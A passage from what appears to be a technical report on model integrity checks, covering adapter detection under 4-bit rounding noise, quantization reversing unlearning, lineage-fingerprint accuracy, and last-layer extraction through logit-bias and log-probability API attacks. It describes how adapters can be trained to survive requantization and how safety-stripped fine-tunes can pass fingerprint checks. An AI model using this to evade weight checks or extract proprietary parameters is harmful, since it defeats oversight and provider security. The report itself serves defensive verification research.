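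The comparison must also cover the scales, because an adapter can change a model's behavior through them alone. Li et al.'s Scale-QLoRA method trains a low-rank correction to the scale of each block of weights and leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged. When they adapted Llama-3.1-8B to four tasks, the codes of all 224 adapted matrices stayed identical to the base model's in every version, yet accuracy at sorting banking questions rose from 49.2% to 93.7%. A fingerprint computed from the codes alone would cover about 90% of the file and still match perfectly, even though the adapted model behaves very differently.

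### Searching for an adapter under the rounding noise

If the examiner has the original weights *W* but doesn't know which quantizer produced the suspect file, an exact rebuild is impossible. They can still unpack the file into full-size matrices *Ŵ* and subtract the original:

*Ŵ* − *W* = Δ*W* + *E*

This difference, the residual, contains any merged adapter, Δ*W*, and the rounding error, *E*. Rounding error spreads over thousands of directions, while an adapter concentrates its change in a few, so an examiner can look for singular values of the residual that are too large to be rounding error.

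Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved how strong a hidden direction has to be before it shows. Take an *n* by *m* matrix of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As the matrix grows, its largest singular value approaches σ(√*n* + √*m*). Adding a single direction of strength θ raises that value only if

θ > σ(*mn*)^(1/4)

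The original result is for noise with variance 1/*m*, where the threshold is (*n*/*m*)^(1/4). Multiplying by σ√*m* gives the version above. Below the threshold, the largest singular value converges to the same limit as for pure noise.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, (*mn*)^(1/4) is 64. If the original weights have standard deviation *s* and 4-bit rounding gives σ = 0.11*s*, the threshold is 64σ, or 7.0*s*. The norm of the original matrix is 4,096*s*, so the smallest detectable change is about 0.17% of it, or 0.18% with the slightly larger error of 0.115*s*. The norm of the rounding error is 11% of the original norm, 64 times as large as the smallest detectable change.

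Above the threshold, the largest singular value of a square matrix becomes θ + *n*σ²/θ, and its singular vectors begin to line up with the hidden direction:

| Strength of the hidden direction, as a share of the matrix's norm | Largest singular value of the residual | Cosine between the direction found and the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% (the threshold) | 128σ | 0 |
| 0.26% | 139σ | 0.75 |
| 0.34% | 160σ | 0.87 |
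| 0.69% | 272σ | 0.97 |

The adapter that the similarity score detected only 6% of the time would be easy to find this way. If its 2% change lay in one direction, it would be almost 12 times the threshold. If the change were spread evenly over 16 directions, each would have a strength of 0.5%, about three times the threshold. If it were spread over 400 directions, roughly as many as Xie and Alanwar found in full fine-tuning, each would have a strength of 0.1%, which is too small to detect. Researchers have used adapters that change weights in a single direction, called rank-1 adapters, to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines whether the effect is robust, and one of its tests uses a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice.

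The 0.17% figure is an illustrative calculation that assumes the errors are independent, centered on zero and equally large everywhere. Real files meet these assumptions only roughly. A group of weights with one outlier has a coarser grid than its neighbors, and therefore more noise. GPTQ passes each column's error on to later columns, which correlates the errors. Both effects can raise the threshold or produce large singular values in a file with no adapter. If the examiner doesn't reverse AWQ's rescaling, part of the original matrix remains in the residual. The theorem also describes a limit for very large matrices, so a direction just above the threshold may be hard to distinguish from chance.

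The examiner could get a better baseline by quantizing the original weights with several known tools and recording the largest singular value of each residual. The examiner also has to account for the number of matrices tested. With 224 matrices, as in Llama-3.1-8B, holding the overall false-alarm rate to 5% requires a rate of about 0.02% per matrix.

An examiner who has only GATE's eight numbers cannot rebuild the file or subtract the original weights, so they can only compare scores.

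### Merging before or after rounding

The search also assumes that the rounding error is independent of the adapter. That depends on whether the developer merged the adapter before or after the weights were rounded.

Suppose the grid values are 0.10 apart and an adapter adds 0.001 to every weight. If the weights already lie on the grid, as in a 4-bit file, each one rounds back to its old value and the update is lost. If the weights come from a 16-bit file, they lie at many points between the 4-bit grid values. About 1% are close enough to a midpoint for the update to change which grid value they round to, and each of those moves by 0.10. The average change is still 0.001, but it comes entirely from those weights, which makes it noisier.

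Merging an adapter into a 16-bit model and then quantizing leaves the update in the residual on average, so the low-rank search can work. But if the adapter is merged into an already quantized model and the result is rounded again, the new rounding error can cancel the update exactly.

This cancellation explains why the accuracy of Li and colleagues' 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B on the banking task fell most of the way back to the unadapted model's 49.2% after merging and requantizing. In 99.4% of 140,000 blocks, the unadapted block was the closest the format could get to the merged weights, so a quantizer that minimizes weight error would tend to delete the adapter. Plain rounding kept 15% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while GPTQ, which is designed to preserve each layer's outputs, kept 94%. In two larger models stored in MXFP4, plain rounding usually reduced accuracy by no more than 3.6 percentage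 points. The reason is unclear, because those models differed from the NVFP4 ones in architecture and block size as well as format.

Even a 16-bit file rounds its weights, so a small enough update can disappear when it is merged. In the Nemotron model that Sandha and colleagues adapted, the median change to a weight was 1.5% of one 16-bit rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights had an update of at least half a step. The update that remained after the merge had a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 to the one they had trained. When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's version of the model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 93% of the update's norm disappeared and no 4-bit codes changed.

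A developer can keep rounding from erasing even a very small update by training an adapter on the quantized base and storing it in a separate file at higher precision, as methods such as QLoRA do. An integrity check then has to cover the adapter file as well as the base.

The other solution is to include the rounding in training. Sandha et al. rounded the merged weights at every training step, so the model trained with the same rounded weights they later released. With a similar method, Li et al. lost at most 0.2 percentage points when merging. *LoTA-QAF* (2025) trains ternary adapters, whose entries take only three values. These adapters move quantized weights along their existing grid, so they merge without loss. A company therefore can't rely on requantization to remove an unauthorized adapter, because whoever made the adapter may have trained it to survive rounding.

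### When quantization undoes unlearning

Rounding can also remove a change that a developer wanted to keep. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on language models that had memorized news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

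The table shows how closely some of their models continued passages from the novels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. GA and NPO are ways of training a model to forget, and GDR and KLR are ways of protecting its other knowledge.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| GA with GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA with KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
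| NPO with GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to plain rounding. They attribute the recovery to the small size of the updates. Unlearning usually uses low learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so most weights round to the same 4-bit values as before. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, found that at least 99.94% of weights fell in the same 4-bit interval before and after unlearning. But they used one grid for a whole matrix or the whole model, much coarser than the grids in ordinary 4-bit files.

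Unchanged codes may be only part of the explanation. These models started at 16 bits, so the few weights that did change should have preserved the update on average. Rounding noise might instead disturb a fragile suppression of knowledge still in the model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) fits this explanation. Its method looks for weights that can be slightly disturbed with little harm, and it reduced recovery of the suppressed knowledge under both GPTQ and AWQ.

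Later work shows that recovery depends heavily on the unlearning method. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised one memorization score from 0 to 71.3 for SimNPO but left it at 0 for GradDiff. The score for the paper's own method fell from 0.90 to 0.87. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits with its method, though 4-bit rounding reduced the model's general ability. Mishra and Mehreen's proposed fix was less convincing, with a best 4-bit memorization score on news articles of 24.2, against 24.4 without the fix.

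Unlearning through a LoRA adapter can also survive rounding to 4 bits. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with higher learning rates, merged them into Llama-2-7B and then rounded the model. With GA and KLR, the score for continuing the novels rose only from 0 to 0.14. They attribute this to the larger updates that LoRA allows. But they also tested models unlearned by full fine-tuning, and rounding never raised those models' memorization scores by more than 1.4 points and often lowered them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that LoRA was the reason the unlearning survived.

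These results mean that a company checking a model's integrity can't assume quantization is harmless just because it approved the 16-bit version. Ordinary quantization can restore material that the developer removed from the approved model through unlearning, even if no one tampers with the model.

### Why size does not measure danger

A weight check that ignores changes below a certain size can miss ones that affect performance. Sandha and colleagues' released model gained more than eight points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though after the merge its adapted weights differed from the original by only 0.003% of their norm. Ordinary 4-bit rounding moves weights about 3,500 times as far, so any size limit that admits a 4-bit copy would also admit this update. The low-rank search would also miss a change this small under 4-bit noise, even if all of it lay in one direction.

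A larger change did not have a larger effect, either. Among four checkpoints from the same training run, the two that had moved farther than the released one solved fewer tasks. Sandha et al. also trained an ordinary adapter with the same data and learning rate, but without rounding during training. Merging this adapter preserved the same share of its update, 34%, but lost most of the benchmark gain.

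These experiments measured a useful skill, but the same problem applies to harmful changes. In Paul's pilot study, adapters trained toward harmful answers and adapters trained toward unhelpful ones had the same size after the same number of training steps. In the full experiment, models with harmful-answer adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for models with unhelpful-answer adapters. For the harmful-answer adapters, compliance generally rose with the length of training, as did the size of the update. Size may therefore help rank adapters made by one known recipe, but an examiner rarely knows the recipe behind an unauthorized change.

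A company can still use the size of a weight change to decide which files to examine first, but it has to test the model's behavior to find out whether a small change is dangerous. It would need to do this even with a cryptographic proof that the update stays within a permitted size or rank.

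## How well lineage checks recognise adapted and quantized models

Most recent lineage checks can match a model to its parent after ordinary fine-tuning, a merged adapter or quantization. They miss relatives mainly when someone has retrained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens or rebuilt its architecture or vocabulary, or when the method's match threshold is set too high. False matches become the bigger problem when an examiner searches a large database, because an error rate of a few percent can produce several wrong parents for one model.

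### Six methods on 56 models

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tested eight models from each of seven families. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and fine-tuned, adapter-based, merged, GPTQ-quantized and distilled variants. The paper compared all 56 models with the base and instruction-tuned model of every family, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. PCS cannot compare GPTQ files directly, so its test excluded the seven GPTQ models.

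At a threshold of 0.5, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 77 of 84 (91.7%) | 0 of 588 |
| ICS | Products of weight matrices | 92 of 98 (93.9%) | 0 of 672 |
| REEF | Activations | 98 of 98 | 672 of 672 |
| CREF | Activations along directions that represent concepts | 98 of 98 | 658 of 672 |
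| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between conflicting prompts | 98 of 98 | 480 of 672 |
| TrFP | Changes in activations from layer to layer | 98 of 98 | 0 of 672 |

A higher threshold would probably have helped AttnDiff, whose scores averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated ones. It would not have helped REEF, because even with the corrected similarity formula, Qwen3-1.7B scored lower against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674) than against Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), which the researchers count as unrelated.

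The paper doesn't name the seven related pairs that PCS missed or the six that ICS missed. PCS's test included no quantized copies, so none of its misses involved one. Two of ICS's misses probably paired the GPTQ copy of OLMo-2-7B with each of that family's two originals, since ICS gave this copy a score of only 0.007 in a separate test. Heavy further training is the most likely cause of the other misses. The published rates combine all types of modification, so they don't show how often each method recognized an adapter-based model.

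### Further training on Llama-2-7B

A second test in the same paper, which compared Llama-2-7B with six of its descendants, shows how much training it takes to hide a model's parent. The fourth column below converts each PCS into the relative size of the weight change, assuming the change is orthogonal to the original weights.

| Descendant | Training tokens | PCS | Implied weight change | ICS | TrFP |
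|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 6% | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 5% | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 3% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 40% | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 159% | 0.018 | 0.999 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 170% | 0.016 | 1.000 |

An adapter that changes the weights by 2% belongs near the top of this table, as does 4-bit rounding, which changes them by about 11%. The adapter's change would have to be about 85 times as large to match Llemma's. The number of training tokens is only a rough guide to how far a model moves from its base. WizardMath trained on 360 times as many tokens as the finance model but stayed closer to Llama-2-7B.

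ICS falls sooner than PCS, partly because it multiplies matrices together. If four matrices change independently and each keeps a similarity of 0.93 to its original, their product has a similarity of about 0.93⁴, or 0.75, to the original product. Chinese-Llama-2's ICS was only 0.463, so the embeddings and the two layers used to calculate ICS had probably changed more than the model as a whole.

### How the threshold affects the results

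Zeng and colleagues tested AWM, which undoes reordering before comparing attention matrices, on 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones. The related pairs included ten for each of six modifications: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding images or audio, and "upcycling" a model into several expert subnetworks. AWM ranked every related pair above every unrelated one. With false matches capped at 1%, three other methods, ICS, PCS and REEF, found 87%, 43% and 30% of the related pairs, respectively.

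None of the six categories tests LoRA or quantization on its own, so AWM's perfect result is only indirect evidence about them. Continued pretraining is a harder test in one respect, because it can change the weights much more than a typical adapter or 4-bit rounding does.

AWM's result also depends on a threshold far below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have missed five of the 60 related pairs. Zeng and colleagues report how many standard deviations each related pair lies from the average unrelated pair. Converted back to similarities, these figures are about 0.38 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, and about 0.04 for a one-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama-3-8B. Both are above 0.015, the highest similarity for any unrelated pair.

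With a lower threshold, ICS can also detect some models it would otherwise miss. In Zeng and colleagues' test, the ICS for Llemma was about eight standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, enough to detect it. ICS still failed on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was 0.57 standard deviations from that average.

Wang and colleagues tested the two versions of GhostSpec on 55 model pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured F1, which penalizes both missed relatives and false matches. The first version scored 0.987 and the second 0.973. The F1 scores for all the methods they tested imply that 38 of the pairs were related, that the first version missed one of these and the second missed two, and that neither falsely matched any of the 17 unrelated pairs.

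The first version gave Llemma a score of 0.953, so it handled heavy retraining much better than PCS did. It also gave 0.503 to OPT-6.7B, an unrelated model from Meta that would have counted as a relative of Llama-2-7B at a threshold of 0.5. For each method, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on these same 55 pairs, so error rates on new models would probably be higher. Like AWM's test, theirs has no separate category for LoRA or quantization.

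### Tests with merged adapters and quantized copies

Thakur and Khoury measured merged LoRA adapters and quantization separately. For each feed-forward block, their method multiplies the output matrix by the input matrix to get *M*, a square matrix of width *d*. Training tends to give *M* a large component along the identity matrix *I*, even in unrelated models. The method subtracts that component and keeps the remainder:

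*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the remainders of matching blocks. Thakur and Khoury tested it on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Merged rank-8 LoRA adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned for one epoch | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
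| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004. The LoRA result fits the calculations for larger models, but it comes from three adapters on very small models. The test did not include 4-bit copies.

Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama-2-7B with public models of the same shape. Its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and Code Llama 0.336. The paper's text gives scores below 0.00005 in absolute value for all seven independent models, but its table lists one at 0.0004. Both figures are far below Code Llama's score. But by their rule, testing seven independent models can only guarantee a false-match rate of at most one in eight. The method also can't compare models with different depths or hidden dimensions, so if someone removed a few layers from a copy, it would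 reject that copy as incompatible.

Cisco tested its Model Provenance Kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, including merged LoRA adapters and several quantization formats. At a threshold of 0.70, it misclassified four of the 111. According to Cisco, all four involved extreme changes, either distilling a 12-layer model into four layers of half the width or rebuilding a model's vocabulary for further training in a specialist field. The kit recognized every standard fine-tune and quantized copy, and it rejected independent models that shared a tokenizer or an architecture.

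Whether the distillation results count as errors depends on the definition of lineage. Cisco counts a formally distilled student as a descendant of its teacher, while Thakur and Khoury treat a low score for such a student as correct. Published accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable, even when two tests include the same kinds of model.

### False matches in a large database

In the main test by He and colleagues, GATE separated all 29 pairs. In a larger test of 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs from 25 models, it had an AUC of 0.987 using the 64 largest singular values of each matrix. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 27 of the 30 related pairs (90%) and wrongly matched four of the 90 unrelated ones (4.4%).

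GATE had the highest AUC with 64 singular values, out of four settings tried on this same set. At a 1% false-match rate, it found 83% of the related pairs with 64 singular values but only 43% with 128, the default in the other tests.

A false-match rate of 4.4% may be tolerable for one comparison, but a search makes many. Cisco's kit came with fingerprints of about 150 base models. If an examiner used GATE to compare an unrelated model with a database of that size, the expected number of false matches would be

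150 × 0.044 ≈ 7

Now suppose the database does contain the model's true parent. The search finds it 90% of the time, but also returns about 6.6 false matches from the other 149 models. Only about 12% of the matches are then correct:

0.9 / (0.9 + 6.6) ≈ 0.12

A match means much more if the examiner already had a reason to suspect one particular parent. If the suspicion was as likely to be right as wrong, a single match raises its probability to

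0.9 / (0.9 + 0.044) ≈ 95%

The false-match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 3,000 to keep the expected number of false matches in the whole search to 0.05. Current tests are too small to demonstrate this. If a method makes no false matches in *n* independent comparisons, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For AWM's 90 unrelated pairs, that limit is 3.3%, or five false matches per search. For TrFP's 672 pairs it is 0.45%, or about 0.7 per search, although those pairs reuse the same 56 models and so provide less evidence than 672 independent ones. AWM's very low scores for unrelated pairs suggest that its true rate is well below the limit.

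An examiner can use the search to make a shortlist, then check each candidate with a second fingerprint. If the second method also had a 4.4% false-match rate and its errors were independent of the first's, the expected number of false matches would fall from seven to about 0.3. Two fingerprints that use the same matrices may produce the same errors, so a second method based on different parts of the model would be better.

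### Qwen's traces in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a parent model can still be detected after another company retrains and releases it. NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from its own. For each of 37 Nemotron models, the researchers used the weight signals in Cisco's kit to find the 15 most similar models in a catalog of 184. They counted how many of these belonged to the Qwen family, which made up 12.0% of the catalog.

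| Documented starting weights | Nemotron models | Average Qwen share of the 15 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% |

Among the 15 models nearest to each Qwen-based Nemotron model, Qwen models were on average 1.74 times as common as in the whole catalog (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). This is evidence that the parent's weights leave a trace, but it isn't a detection rate. On average, only about three of the 15 were Qwen models, though some of the others may have been Nemotron models with the same Qwen parent, which would also be correct neighbors.

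The study also used a fingerprint from the company VAIL, computed from a model's outputs instead of its weights. Qwen models made up 14.9% of a separate catalog of 1,159 models. Their share of the 100 models with the nearest fingerprints was 28.1% for Nemotron models built from Qwen, 20.4% for those built from NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those built from Llama.

The middle group's behavior was unusually similar to Qwen's, although its weights were not. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could make the models behave alike without any shared weights. Chang and colleagues consider this explanation possible but can't rule out differences between the two catalogs. They say high similarity is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove derivation or the inheritance of any particular vulnerability.

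### Do LoRA and quantization defeat lineage checks?

The evidence suggests that lineage checks usually recognise models with ordinary adapters and quantized copies. Merging adapters barely changed Thakur and Khoury's score, Cisco's kit passed its LoRA and quantization test cases, and TrFP found every related model in a test that included adapter-based and GPTQ models.

Quantization causes more trouble than adapters do. PCS can't read packed quantized files, and ICS has an unexplained failure on quantized OLMo-2-7B. A strict threshold can also reject a genuine copy. The 8-bit copy in GATE's tests passes at a threshold of 0.90 but would fail at 0.95. TrFP scores barely change after hundreds of billions of tokens of training, but they averaged only 0.880 for three GPTQ copies.

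None of these tests reports a separate detection rate for the common combination of a merged adapter and 4-bit quantization. The earlier estimate of 0.9938 for a 2% adapter under 4-bit rounding suggests such a model would be easy to recognize by comparing unpacked weights directly.

### What a match cannot show

The tolerance that makes these methods good at tracing lineage also hides changes that matter for safety. Developers often use instruction tuning to teach a model which requests to refuse. On GATE, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 1.0000 against their instruction-tuned versions, and AWM gave Llama-2-7B and its chat version 0.9993. A file could therefore match an approved assistant almost perfectly even if it contained only the base model, with none of the assistant's safety training.

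GATE can't reliably distinguish one company's fine-tune of a model from another's. Hermes-3 and Aloe-Beta, two separate fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.9999 against each other. A company that had tested and approved Hermes-3 therefore couldn't rely on a high GATE score to rule out that someone had replaced it with Aloe-Beta, or with a copy of Hermes-3 trained to stop refusing harmful requests.

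## Why a weight check cannot be run through an API

Every check described so far requires a file of weights or the activations inside a running model. An API returns answers instead, and weights with different fingerprints can produce the same answers. Some APIs have returned enough detail for researchers to reconstruct part of a model's last layer, but nobody has a practical way to recover the rest of a large model from API output.

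### What the checks need and what APIs return

The table sets the white-box access that each check needs beside the closest thing an API returns.

| Check | What the examiner needs from the suspect model | Closest thing an API returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signed manifest | Every byte of the files | A model name, which the provider chooses |
| PCS | All the weights | Nothing |
| ICS, AWM | Embeddings and certain matrices from inside the layers | Nothing |
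| GATE | The gate matrix of every layer | Nothing |
| REEF, TrFP | Activations for a fixed set of inputs | Log-probabilities of a few tokens, computed from the final activations |
| Search for an adapter under rounding noise | The unpacked weights, to subtract the original from | Nothing |

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, a response contains the generated text, the model's name, the reason the text ended and the number of tokens used. The customer can also ask for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens. At each position, the API returns these for the chosen token and for up to 20 of the most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.

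The same page lists a field called "system_fingerprint", which OpenAI has deprecated. This is a label for the provider's backend configuration, meant to help customers notice when the backend changes. It can't be compared with a fingerprint computed from weights.

OpenAI warns that support for these settings differs between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, one user got a log-probability for the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but a server error when requesting two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4-mini.

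Other providers have returned less. Anthropic's published example response for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, contains the text, model name, stop reason and token counts, but no log-probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) compared 11 providers in March 2025. Four returned no log-probabilities, two returned only the chosen token's, and five returned those of the top 5 or top 20 tokens.

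### Why answers do not determine the fingerprint

The argument has four steps:

1. A weight fingerprint depends only on the weights.
2. An answer depends on the weights, the prompt, any hidden instructions or adapter the provider adds, the sampling settings and the serving software.
3. Different weights can produce the same answers.
4. If two sets of weights produce the same answers but have different fingerprints, no calculation on those answers can give the right fingerprint for both.

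The weights of a 7B model at 16 bits per weight take up 112 billion bits. A 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens can convey at most about 17 bits per token, or 8,500 bits. Distinguishing every possible set of weights would therefore take at least about 13 million such answers, even if the server always picks the most likely token and no bit of any answer is redundant.

Collecting more answers would not solve the problem, because some changes to the weights do not change any answer. Two examples described earlier are reordering the hidden units and rotating the whole hidden dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, prove that outputs cannot reveal such a rotation in transformers with the usual normalization layers.

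Outputs don't determine the published fingerprints, even those designed to ignore reordering or rotation. They could do so only if models with identical outputs always had the same fingerprint. The rescaling trick described earlier, for example, changes a model's GATE fingerprint but not its outputs, so an outsider with unlimited exact outputs still couldn't tell which of the two GATE fingerprints was correct.

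ICS has a similar weakness when the number of queries is limited. The version tested earlier uses the embeddings of 4,096 rare tokens. In a model that stores its input embeddings separately from its output matrix, someone could replace those embeddings with random numbers. The ICS would probably fall close to zero, but no answer would change unless one of those tokens appeared in the prompt or the answer.

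Identical weights can also give different answers. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on their own machines, always choosing the most likely token, and compared the outputs with those from several API services. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to differences in software and small variations in GPU arithmetic. A customer who sees a different answer therefore can't conclude that the provider changed the weights.

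Answers can still serve as evidence. If an examiner has a short list of candidate models, statistical tests can show which one best fits the answers. But this is a conclusion about behavior, which several sets of weights may share.

### Recovering the last layer from log-probabilities

The main exception to the argument concerns a model's last matrix, which turns its final activations into one score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, the logits follow a pattern that outsiders can detect. Carlini and colleagues independently discovered how to exploit this pattern through commercial APIs, as did Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

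Consider a model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its final activations are two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its last matrix turns them into the logits *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. An outsider sees only the last column of this table:

| Prompt | Final activations (hidden) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| Second | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| Third | 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5, −5 |

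The third list of logits is twice the second minus the first. Any further list would also be a combination of the first two, so the outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is two. In general, let *W* be the last matrix, with one row per token and *d* columns, and let *H* hold the final activations for many prompts, one prompt per column. The table of logits is

*Q* = *WH*

and its rank, the number of independent columns, can't exceed *d*. The outsider collects logits for more than *d* prompts and counts the singular values of *Q* that are clearly above zero. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the sharp drop after 2,047 values.

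The outsider also learns which lists of logits are possible. In the example, they form a plane in four-dimensional space. This does not reveal *W* itself, because for any invertible *d* by *d* matrix *G*,

*WH* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*H*)

The outsider can recover *WG* for some unknown matrix *G*, but *G* can change the singular values, so the outsider cannot compute even a spectral fingerprint of the single matrix *W*.

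APIs did not return full lists of logits, so both teams used a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Suppose the API returns the top five log-probabilities. The customer adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which brings them into the top five along with the token that was already likeliest, *R*. If *y* is a returned log-probability and *z* an original logit, then for each boosted token *i*,

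*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

Each query reveals four logits relative to *R*, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt.

This was still cheap for small models. With permission from OpenAI, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to the unknown *G*, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these dimensions but asked the researchers not to publish them. Working separately, Finlayson and colleagues saw the singular values of GPT-3.5 Turbo drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated the count.

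### What providers changed and what later work recovered

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Hiding log-probabilities means the attack requires more queries, but it doesn't stop the attack if customers can still set a logit bias, because they can adjust the bias until a different token comes first. The best method without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they were available.

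Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now return only the chosen token's log-probability and have removed logit bias. OpenAI's reference page still lists logit bias and the top 20 log-probabilities, though a listed setting may not work for every model.

Ellis and colleagues showed that some information leaks even through the stricter kind of API. Their attack, NightVision, uses odd prompts that make many different next tokens plausible. It samples up to a million answers per prompt, records the log-probability of whichever token appears, and builds a table from the tokens that turned up under many of the same prompts. The singular values of this table give an estimate of the hidden dimension. NightVision then times the model's responses to long prompts to estimate its depth,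 because the attention calculation takes time roughly proportional to

number of layers × (prompt length)² × hidden dimension

The researchers tested the attack on 32 open models that they ran themselves. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. It gives only a rough description of the architecture, which unrelated models can share.

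In principle, full log-probabilities could reveal more about the last layer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) note in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the final normalization step scales every activation vector to the same length, which puts them all on a sphere. The last matrix stretches and rotates that sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. Fitting the ellipse would reveal the matrix's singular values, which the earlier attack could not recover. They did this for a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64.

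Large models are much harder. A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million full lists of log-probabilities. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost an estimated $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of the dimension. By a rough extrapolation, fitting would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model.

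Recovering the entire last matrix would still reveal only a small part of the model. In Llama-3-70B, that matrix has 128,256 × 8,192 entries, or about 1.05 billion, which is 1.5% of the model's weights. The attention and feed-forward matrices that GATE, GhostSpec and AWM use would remain unknown. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because the calculations there are nonlinear.

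Two 2026 papers study how to recover weights under much easier conditions than a chat API provides. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* studies recovering attention weights in a simplified setting. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* recovers the directions of a feed-forward block's first-layer weights, but the attacker must be able to choose the block's numerical inputs and read its raw outputs. A chat API doesn't allow this, because it accepts tokens, which many other layers process before and after any given block.

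### Using the last layer to detect changes

The set of logits a model can produce can still serve as a limited fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) collected this set, which they call the model's image, for successive training checkpoints of Pythia-70M. One full list of logits was enough to identify the checkpoint that produced it. They suggest that customers could monitor a hosted model this way. If the logits changed but the image stayed the same, the provider might have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

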